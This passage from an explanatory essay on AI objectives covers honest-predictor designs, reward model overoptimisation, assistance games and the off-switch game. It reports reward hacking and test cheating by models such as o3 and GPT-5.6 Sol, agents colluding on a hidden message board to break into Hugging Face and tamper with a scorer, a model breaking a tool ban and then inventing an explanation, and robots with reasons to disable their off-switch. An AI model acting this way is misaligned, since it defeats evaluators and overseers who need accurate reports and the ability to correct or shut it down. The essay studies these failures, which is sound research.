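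Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a more formal version centred on a Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which combines starting probabilities with a fixed body of data. They call the system honest if this is its only target, although the target can be wrong when the data are poor.

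Before training, a process called *contextualisation* rewrites most of the source text as records of who said what. For example, a forum post that says a vaccine is dangerous becomes the statement that a certain user wrote this on a certain date. The claim that the vaccine is dangerous is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability. This is meant to make the Predictor explain what people write instead of imitating it, so that it does not pick up their goals. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that bear on a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and users can read the statements.

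The main safeguard is *consequence invariance*, which means that training must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between saved versions by how well they performed in use. Krueger and colleagues' experiments show why the second restriction matters. Later events may enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

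Bengio and colleagues handle performative forecasts by having the Predictor estimate what would happen if each possible answer were published. In the bank example, it would estimate a 10 percent chance of a run if the published forecast were 10 percent, and a 95 percent chance if it were 95 percent. Separate code would then choose between the two accurate forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit. This is better than leaving the choice to the scoring rule or to luck, but it is still a decision, and whoever writes the criteria has to specify what counts as a better outcome.

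The same code contains a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause a specified harm. Suppose the harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the system withholds the answer and a 1 in 100 chance if it releases it. Releasing the answer then raises the logarithm of the odds of harm by about 2.3, and if that exceeds the threshold, the system gives no answer.

### How strong is the safety argument?

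Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of harm even behind the guardrail:

probability ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all possible Predictors are grouped by training loss. C measures how much training could increase that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous at any level of loss, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the theorem does not supply real ones.

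They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require the Predictor to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way, which a random network is very unlikely to do. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harmful results.

The argument for a small R is convincing if the errors are independent, but a network that had acquired a goal would make all of them for the same reason, so such networks could be much more common than multiplying the chances of separate mistakes would suggest. Bengio and colleagues reply that the pattern of errors is rare whatever causes it, and that C covers any accidental tendency of training to favour it. The theorem shows which two quantities matter, but how much reassurance it gives depends on evidence about their size.

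The guarantee also applies only to harm as estimated under the Bayesian posterior, which could miss a danger that the data do not reveal. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, and agents that people build around a Predictor. The paper states what contextualisation must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

LawZero acknowledges most of these limits in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper in July, but says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim fits the Predictor's training better than the complete system, because a guardrail that withholds answers will sometimes withhold a useful one.

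Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero then had about 25 researchers and planned to have about 70 by the end of the year. Its non-technical overview describes agency as consisting of intelligence, goals and the means to act. The Scientist AI is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

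### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a strong predictor can give it the means to act. A short program could list some possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one, and repeat from the new situation. The predictor would still only report its best estimates, but the whole system would be an agent with a fixed objective.

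Bengio and colleagues accept this and say their guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor in an agent. They argue that the goal would then be in code that people can read rather than in a network's weights. They also hope an honest predictor could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by blocking actions it predicts would cause harm.

A guardrail of this kind faces a harder test than a forecaster does. Suppose it fails to recognise one harmful plan in 10,000. If an agent proposes 50,000 different harmful plans because they all score well on its objective, about five will pass. Even if the guardrail's mistakes are unintended and unrelated, the agent's search finds them. Limiting the number of proposals and training the guardrail on its past failures would both help. The theorem about a single Predictor does not cover this situation.

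People also have strong reasons to build agents. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push them to do so. If human review takes up half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

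Branwen also argues that agents will be better at prediction itself, because they can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that can stop early, or change which treatments it tests in response to results, often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Given enough data, an agent can in principle always do at least as well as a tool, since it could learn not to act whenever acting does not help.

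One reply is that predictors and agents may specialise. Training on a large, fixed collection of data produces predictive ability very efficiently, so a predictor could do most of the intellectual work even inside an agent. Bengio and colleagues would let separate, auditable code handle tasks such as searching for information. But their argument also assumes that the data were collected neutrally, so a program that chose its own experiments would need scrutiny too. Branwen compares performance, which gives companies a reason to prefer agents but does not make a predictor less safe where people will accept slower or less complete automation.

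The economic argument is hard to dismiss, and LawZero's own plans partly support it. LawZero says its current research directions include agentic extensions of the Scientist AI.

### Can a predictor plan internally?

A predictor might also learn to plan without being designed to. To predict a grandmaster's next move, a network would benefit from working out which moves are good, which may require looking several moves ahead. Branwen argues that a sufficiently intelligent tool will contain such search processes, and that they might discover and carry out dangerous plans of their own.

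Planning a chess player's moves is different from planning the effects of a prediction. If training compares the network's output with moves from old games, it rewards the first kind of planning but not the second. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between modelling an agent and being one. However, a network that has learned to plan in general could conceivably plan the effects of its own outputs, even though training never rewarded this. Researchers use the term *inner optimiser* for a search process that arises inside a trained network and pursues its own objective.

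Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous inner optimiser would have to either appear in the Explainer's statements, where an auditor might find it, or cause a sustained pattern of wrong predictions, which would raise the training loss. They concede that a network might represent beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements, and that they have only partly solved this problem. Training loss is also a less reliable sign if the network makes its errors only after training has finished.

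To conceal a goal during training, a network would need some way to tell training from use. In a study that LawZero lists among its publications, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of several language models, which are networks that predict text, and asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could identify it easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell random noise from dropout, a technique engineers have used during training that switches off parts of a network. The researchers therefore discuss whether dropout could signal that training is under way. The models identified these disturbances when asked, so the study does not show that any of them uses such a signal to conceal a goal.

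## Which role does a large language model play?

A large language model starts out predicting text and can end up running commands on a computer. It is the same network throughout, but engineers score its output differently at each stage of training, and its role changes with the scoring method.

### Predicting the next word

Developers first train the network on an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. For a text made up of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, the loss is

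−[ln q(w₁) + ln q(w₂ | w₁) + ln q(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …],

where q is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. A word that it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. This is the log loss, so the network does best by matching how often each word follows in texts of that kind.

A large language model plays the perception role because it predicts words that are already in a file, and its predictions cannot change them. It predicts what people write, which is not always true. If 90 of every 100 texts containing "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 10 with "Sydney", the best prediction gives "Sydney" a probability of 10 percent.

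To make the network write, a program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each prediction is now an action, but training has not rewarded the model for the effects of its output, just as it had not for the network that imitated human drivers. Developers usually then train the model on good answers that people have written. The loss stays the same, so the model is still imitating its training examples.

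### Turning ratings into an objective

Comparing two answers is much quicker than writing one, so developers also pay people to say which of two answers is better. They then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number r, to predict these choices. The usual assumption is that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 percent if A's number is 1 higher than B's, and 95 percent if it is 3 higher. Training compares these predictions with choices that people have already made, so the reward model also starts out in the perception role.

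Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the original language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores whatever the language model has just written, much as a reader responds to a headline by clicking or not, and there is no longer a stored correct answer to compare it with. Writing an answer is therefore now an action that training selects for its score.

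The unchanged reward model now serves as the objective. When it only predicted choices, overrating a strange answer made it slightly less accurate. Now the same error trains the language model to write more answers of that kind. A planner likewise favours plans that its world model overestimates. Because engineers normally keep the reward model frozen during this stage, changing people's tastes would not increase the language model's reward, but exploiting the reward model's mistakes can increase it a lot.

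Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how much of the gain even harmless errors use up. Suppose that an answer's number is its true value plus independent random noise, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. An answer with the number x then has an expected true value of

x × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that the reward model scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average, so half of the apparent improvement is noise. An answer scored 6 has an average true value of 3, so harder optimisation still helps. If the true value falls as the score rises, the reward model must be making a worse kind of error, such as overrating answers unlike any that the raters saw.

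### How far can engineers optimise a reward model?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found such a fall. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the small models and scored those answers with the large one.

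They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, K, which is zero when the new policy gives the same answers as the old one and grows as it favours answers that the old one rarely gave. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest number. This gives K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of K, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward followed two curves:

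best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. It is back to zero when d is 5, though getting there would take about 200 billion answers. The best-of-n curve is more than a description after the fact, because the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

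Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the results were little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same K. A penalty for moving away from the old policy, which engineers often add as a safeguard, had the same effect as stopping training early.

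Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

These experiments used models that are now old, and Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons provide the only information about which answers are better. They prove that the average gain over the old policy is at most

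σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that stays close to the old one cannot gain much, however good its reward model. With few comparisons it cannot gain much either, however far it moves, because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and the best of those is only so good.

In the experiment, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion. For the smallest model, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward, plain ln M for 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M for 57.1 percent. Those results give little reason to prefer one logarithmic rule over the other, but the square root fit better for the larger models. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of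 the labels.

Under this rule, extra ratings quickly lose their value. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M from about 2.5 to about 3.6, so 500 times as much data gives roughly 40 percent more benefit. The rule also implies that engineers should increase K only about as fast as ln M. They would still have trouble knowing when to stop, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true reward, and a company that relies on human raters cannot see that reward without paying for new ratings. The researchers also selected or reweighted answers from an existing model and did not train a new policy.

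### Tasks that a program can mark

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer without a reward model. Rewards based on such checks are called *verifiable rewards*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives them as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The developer needs a way to recognise a correct solution but doesn't need an example of one. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), such training may find strategies that no human demonstrated, if search, tools or new information bring them within the model's reach. A model that never finds a successful strategy gets no reward to learn from.

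A checking program is still a proxy. If the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the checker tests it on three lists, a function that only stores the three right answers will pass.

Developers also connect the model to tools. The model writes a command, another program executes it, and the result becomes part of the text that the model reads next. The path from output to score now runs through the outside world:

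command → files and programs → test result → reward.

This is the decision role in its plainest form. Sometimes there is also a shorter path:

command → scorer → reward.

An agent working on a computer may be able to read the code that will mark its work, or even change it.

| Training stage | What the score depends on | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Words already in a file | Perception |
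| Example answers | Answers people have already written | Perception |
| Ratings | A reward model's response to a new answer | Decision |
| Checkable tasks with tools | What the model's commands did | Decision |

### Cheating in tests

In 2025, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 engaged in reward hacking in about 1 to 2 percent of test cases. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a task in which o3 was supposed to make a program run fast but instead replaced the functions that measured the time.

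A year later, cheating was common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

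| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, and excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, though it adds that the wording of the task can affect the rate. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

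In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

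The agents had already found a way to cheat on the test. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, the agents most often said they were joining the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Such reasoning is an imperfect record of what caused the behaviour, but it fits what the agents did, since many of their other projects also concerned the scorer. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

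Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at how the test awarded marks. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news article, they found that an agent that could not solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Suppose that success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, a detected cheat loses c, and a fraction p of cheats succeed. Cheating then has the higher expected score whenever

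c < p / (1 − p).

With c = 0, cheating is worthwhile if it has any chance of success. If one cheat in ten succeeded, a penalty of 0.12 would remove the incentive, but if nine in ten did, the penalty would have to exceed 9. A penalty therefore works well only when the scorer is already good at catching cheats.

A test does not normally change a model's weights, so the marks in July can explain the behaviour only if the agents had already learned to pursue marks. Experiments suggest that they could have. In one, described by Financiarul, the AI company Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its training tasks. The model then became more likely to break rules in new simulations, and in one it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models learned to exploit loopholes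 in four controlled environments, and that ordinary monitoring of their performance could easily miss this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to check whether incidents like the July attack trace back to particular training runs.

This kind of training does not inevitably produce reward hacking, or at least not its visible forms. The security company Gray Swan later compared leading models in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8 percent of attempts, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A low rate could mean that the developer removed the tendency, or that the model has become better at recognising a test. METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that it found the openness of the misbehaviour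 somewhat reassuring and might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less.

### Does the reward become the goal?

It is tempting to conclude that these models want high scores because training rewarded them for high scores. Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking appeared earlier, argued in a 2022 essay that this does not follow. The simplest form of policy search shows why. After each action a, taken on seeing o, the training program changes the network's weights by

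step size × R × ∇ ln π(a | o).

The last factor is the direction that the weights would have to move to make that action more likely, and the reward R determines how far they move. The network never receives R as an input. A high reward strengthens whatever inside the network led to the action, which might be a goal, a habit or a rule of thumb. Similarly, a child whose parents give her sweets for practising the piano may end up loving music, loving sweets, or only becoming skilled at playing.

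In a well-known experiment that supports this, researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, as recounted in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). During training the two policies would have taken the same actions and earned the same rewards, so the formula could not favour either. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, and it occurred even though the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

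In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues worked out a theory of how this could happen in a more capable system. Training searches through possible networks for one that scores well, and the network it finds may be an optimiser too, searching through possible plans for one that serves its own objective. That objective only has to agree with the reward on the training tasks. Natural selection, for instance, favoured people who left many descendants, but people have goals of their own and use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network with a different objective that could recognise it was in training, and scored well so that training would leave its objective unchanged. They argued that such a network was possible, but did not claim that any existing network was like this.

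Russell's remark that common reinforcement learners hold no representation of their objective fits Turner's argument. But Russell also told 80,000 Hours that the machine is "just an optimizer of that objective", and Turner's argument applies to that claim too. The trained agent in the video game was not optimising for collecting coins. The standard model correctly describes the process that produced the agent, but wrongly predicts what the agent does once the coin is somewhere else.

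Language models also complicate Russell's remark. Their training data includes a great deal about exams, marking schemes and software tests, so they can represent a grader even though the training algorithm gives them no description of one. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment it was being evaluated in. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark and colleagues, suggests that training would favour such reasoning, because working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well on almost any task.

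A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents that made them believe the grader rewards behaviour that conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measured how often the models acted on those beliefs and how often they did what users or developers wanted. This resembles the rewiring experiment, except that the model adjusts its behaviour to new beliefs about the reward, not to new rewards.

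The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different points during its reinforcement learning. They found that reward-seeking increased as training went on. To check the method, they also tested a smaller model that they had trained to hack rewards. According to Apollo Research, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for the unmodified model.

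This is the best evidence so far that reward can become something like a goal. It doesn't contradict Turner, who denied only that this happens automatically. It also doesn't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The July attack doesn't fit a simple picture of reward-seeking, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information about the scorer. That makes little sense for an agent that cares only about its own score, unless it had already given up on its task.

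The o3 versions had also had no safety training, so they may differ from the model OpenAI released. In an online debate, one critic objected that Anthropic's released models often recognise a test and still behave well. Schoen, a co-author of the paper, replied that they do so because of their safety training, and predicted that an earlier version without it would resemble o3.

The fix depends on which of these has happened. If a model pursues whatever the grader rewards, a better grader will improve its behaviour, at least where the model expects to be graded. If it has learned to run to the right, improving the reward for coins won't help, and the designers have to put the coin in different places during training.

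### Can written instructions replace a fixed objective?

Another objection to the standard model is that people no longer give language models a fixed objective. A user can ask for a translation in one message and a tax calculation in the next, and the model switches between them without retraining. Developers also publish long documents of principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how a model should weigh helpfulness against honesty and possible harm. A model trained on human text can also fill in much of what an instruction leaves out. For example, almost any current model asked to plan a high-protein dinner would avoid suggesting the pet cat as an ingredient, even if the user hadn't ruled it out.

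All of this makes a real difference to how the systems behave, and Russell's examples of literal-minded machines fit them badly. But the fixed objective has moved rather than disappeared. If g is an instruction, reinforcement learning looks for a policy that

maximises E[R(g, outcome)],

where the average runs over many different instructions. The instruction changes from task to task, and the rule R for marking the outcome does not. To the network, the instruction is part of what it observes. Training teaches it to follow the instruction insofar as R rewards following it, and if R pays the same for passing a test by a forbidden route, the words that forbid the route carry little weight.

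The evidence shows that models have broken rules stated in plain English to get better scores. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated by using strategies that the task had ruled out. The Decoder reports that in a separate test, o3 accepted an instruction not to use a certain tool, used it anyway to finish faster, and then invented another explanation for its success.

The best argument for the opposing view is that developers can reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of good behaviour, including in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. If these results hold up, reward can instil something broader than a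 habit of pleasing one grader. The benchmarks alone cannot settle this, because a model that had learned what graders of good behaviour look for would also do well on them. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would be a better test.

Developers also need a way to apply the principles during training. Paying people to check millions of answers against a long document would be too expensive, so developers give much of that work to another language model. This second model is a reward model with written criteria, and training will favour answers that exploit its misreadings of them.

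## What changes if the machine is uncertain about its objective?

When a grader misreads its written criteria, a developer can improve the criteria, but training will still treat the grader's next marks as final. Russell instead proposes a machine whose job is to give people what they want. It would not know at the start what that is, and would keep learning from them as it worked.

### Three principles and a game

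*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles, which Russell first gave in *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine has only one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know what those preferences are.
3. It ultimately has to learn them from what people do.

"Preferences" here covers everything people care about in how the future turns out. "What people do" includes giving orders, asking for things and leaving things alone. For example, if a vase has stood in a busy hallway for years without being broken, that is evidence that the household wants it intact.

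An *assistance game* is a mathematical version of these principles. A person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward,

R(s, h, m; θ),

where s is the state of the world, h is the person's action, m is the machine's action and θ stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The machine starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible θ, and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. It has to choose actions that maximise the expected total of R, although it never observes θ directly.

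The person in this game can also teach the robot. Someone who knows that a robot is watching might slowly lay one place at the table and then stop, and the robot can treat this as a lesson instead of concluding that the person wants a table laid for one. Russell compares the arrangement to employment, except that the machine has no interests of its own.

### When does uncertainty make a difference?

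Suppose a robot has to bring someone a drink, and it estimates a 60 percent chance that they want coffee and a 40 percent chance that they want tea. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth nothing, so coffee is worth 6 on average and tea 4. If the robot cannot find out more, it will behave just like a robot with a fixed objective that values coffee at 6 and tea at 4, so the uncertainty makes no difference.

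Now suppose the robot can ask, but the interruption subtracts 0.5 from its score. The uncertain robot asks, brings the right drink and scores 9.5 instead of 6. The robot with the fixed objective has no reason to ask, because no answer would change the values it puts on coffee and tea.

Designers can therefore replace an uncertain objective with its average only if the machine can get no further evidence about it. Russell concludes that his proposal differs from the standard model mainly in that the machine keeps getting information about preferences from people while it runs.

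### The off-switch game

The best-known result about such machines concerns the incentive to avoid shutdown, which almost any fixed objective creates. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action of uncertain value to a person. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer by telling the person its plan and letting them either allow the action or switch the robot off.

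Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person can tell which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring is best. Compared with acting at once, it avoids the bad outcome, which is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4. Compared with switching off, it keeps the good outcome, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot's gain over its best alternative is the smaller of these, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief about the action's value U:

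gain = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

Neither term can be negative, so a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly. It gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It needs no special shutdown rule to make it defer, because letting the person decide serves that person better.

The result depends on a link between the person's decision and the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth only 2, so the robot would do better to act at once.

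A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 has nothing to learn from the person. Acting is worth 10, and deferring to the person is worth 10 if the person never makes a mistake and less otherwise. The robot is therefore at best indifferent to its off-switch, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch.

### What if the person makes mistakes?

Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

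0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This is more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below 1/3. A robot that expects a higher error rate will bypass the person, because by its own estimates that is the better choice.

A machine sometimes should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and a toddler offered a big red off-switch would probably press it for no good reason.

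Their more detailed model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action of value U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is about 2.718 and β measures how unreliable the person is. With β = 10, the person would block the good action 27 percent of the time and allow the bad one 12 percent of the time. Deferring would be worth about 5.4, so the robot would still defer.

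If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain. The second is the loss if the person overruled the robot at random.

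A designer who wants a machine to be both safe and useful has to get the amount of uncertainty about right, because a machine that knows nothing about what people want cannot pick out a good action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

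### Is learning preferences perception or decision?

Estimating what somebody wants looks like perception. If the person's preferences are already settled, the machine's estimate cannot change them and is either right or wrong, like a label on a photograph.

But a pedestrian detector supplies only the probabilities of different states of the world. In an assistance game, the learned predictor supplies the probabilities of different utilities too:

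expected value of m = Σ P(θ | what the person did) × R(s, h, m; θ).

An error in P is now an error in the objective that the machine acts on. A pedestrian detector that mistakes a shadow for a person makes the car brake unnecessarily, but an error in the estimate of how much people want to avoid being hit affects every decision the car makes.

Reward models also turn a prediction about people into an objective, and a language model can score higher by exploiting their errors. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's true preferences, so the machine cannot raise it by producing evidence that misleads its own estimator. This is a real advantage in theory, but the planner in a working system can use only the estimate, so it will still favour actions that the estimate wrongly rates highly.

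Engineers also have trouble checking the machine's estimate of what people want. They can compare a pneumonia detector's outputs with confirmed diagnoses, but they have no record of people's true preferences.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. An assistant tries to help a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, the assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

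PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly failed. It had to learn to guess the house and act on its guesses at the same time, from a reward that also depended on the person's actions. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even the best version built only 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates perception from decision. One part of its network predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and is trained by comparing its predictions with the real plan. Another part predicts the person's next action. A search procedure like the one in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses both predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Laidlaw and colleagues had expected the separation to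 help, and the result supports using it when the reward is too noisy to train both perception and decision.

They also needed a realistic simulated person to train the assistant with. Programs that built as efficiently as possible predicted real people's actions poorly, so the final version combined planning with imitation of recorded human players. They used this simulated person to compare the assistant with one that imitated an expert human helper, which is similar to how developers train language models on example answers.

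| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than without help. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the others.

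These are the best practical results for the approach so far, but they come from an unusually convenient setting. The assistant did not know which house the player wanted, but it had been trained on thousands of plans from the same collection. Its designers also knew exactly how to score any house against any plan, whereas nobody can score a person's life or a society that way.

The experiment also shows how easily a shared objective can go wrong. To make PPO's task easier, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

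They suggest training language models in the same way. A simulated user would have a hidden task, the model would talk to the user over many turns, and a second language model would judge whether the conversation had accomplished the task. This would reward the model for asking clarifying questions, but it would also bring back a grader that the model could learn to exploit.

### New results on teaching and learning

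*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that uncertainty about what a person wants is not enough to make a robot correctable. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot assigns a 75 percent probability to the person wanting one at the side and one on top.

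The person puts a block at the side. A literal-minded robot assumes that people act as though they were building alone. Somebody who wanted the other shape could have started with either block, so the robot expects them to start at the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants both blocks at the side rises only to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

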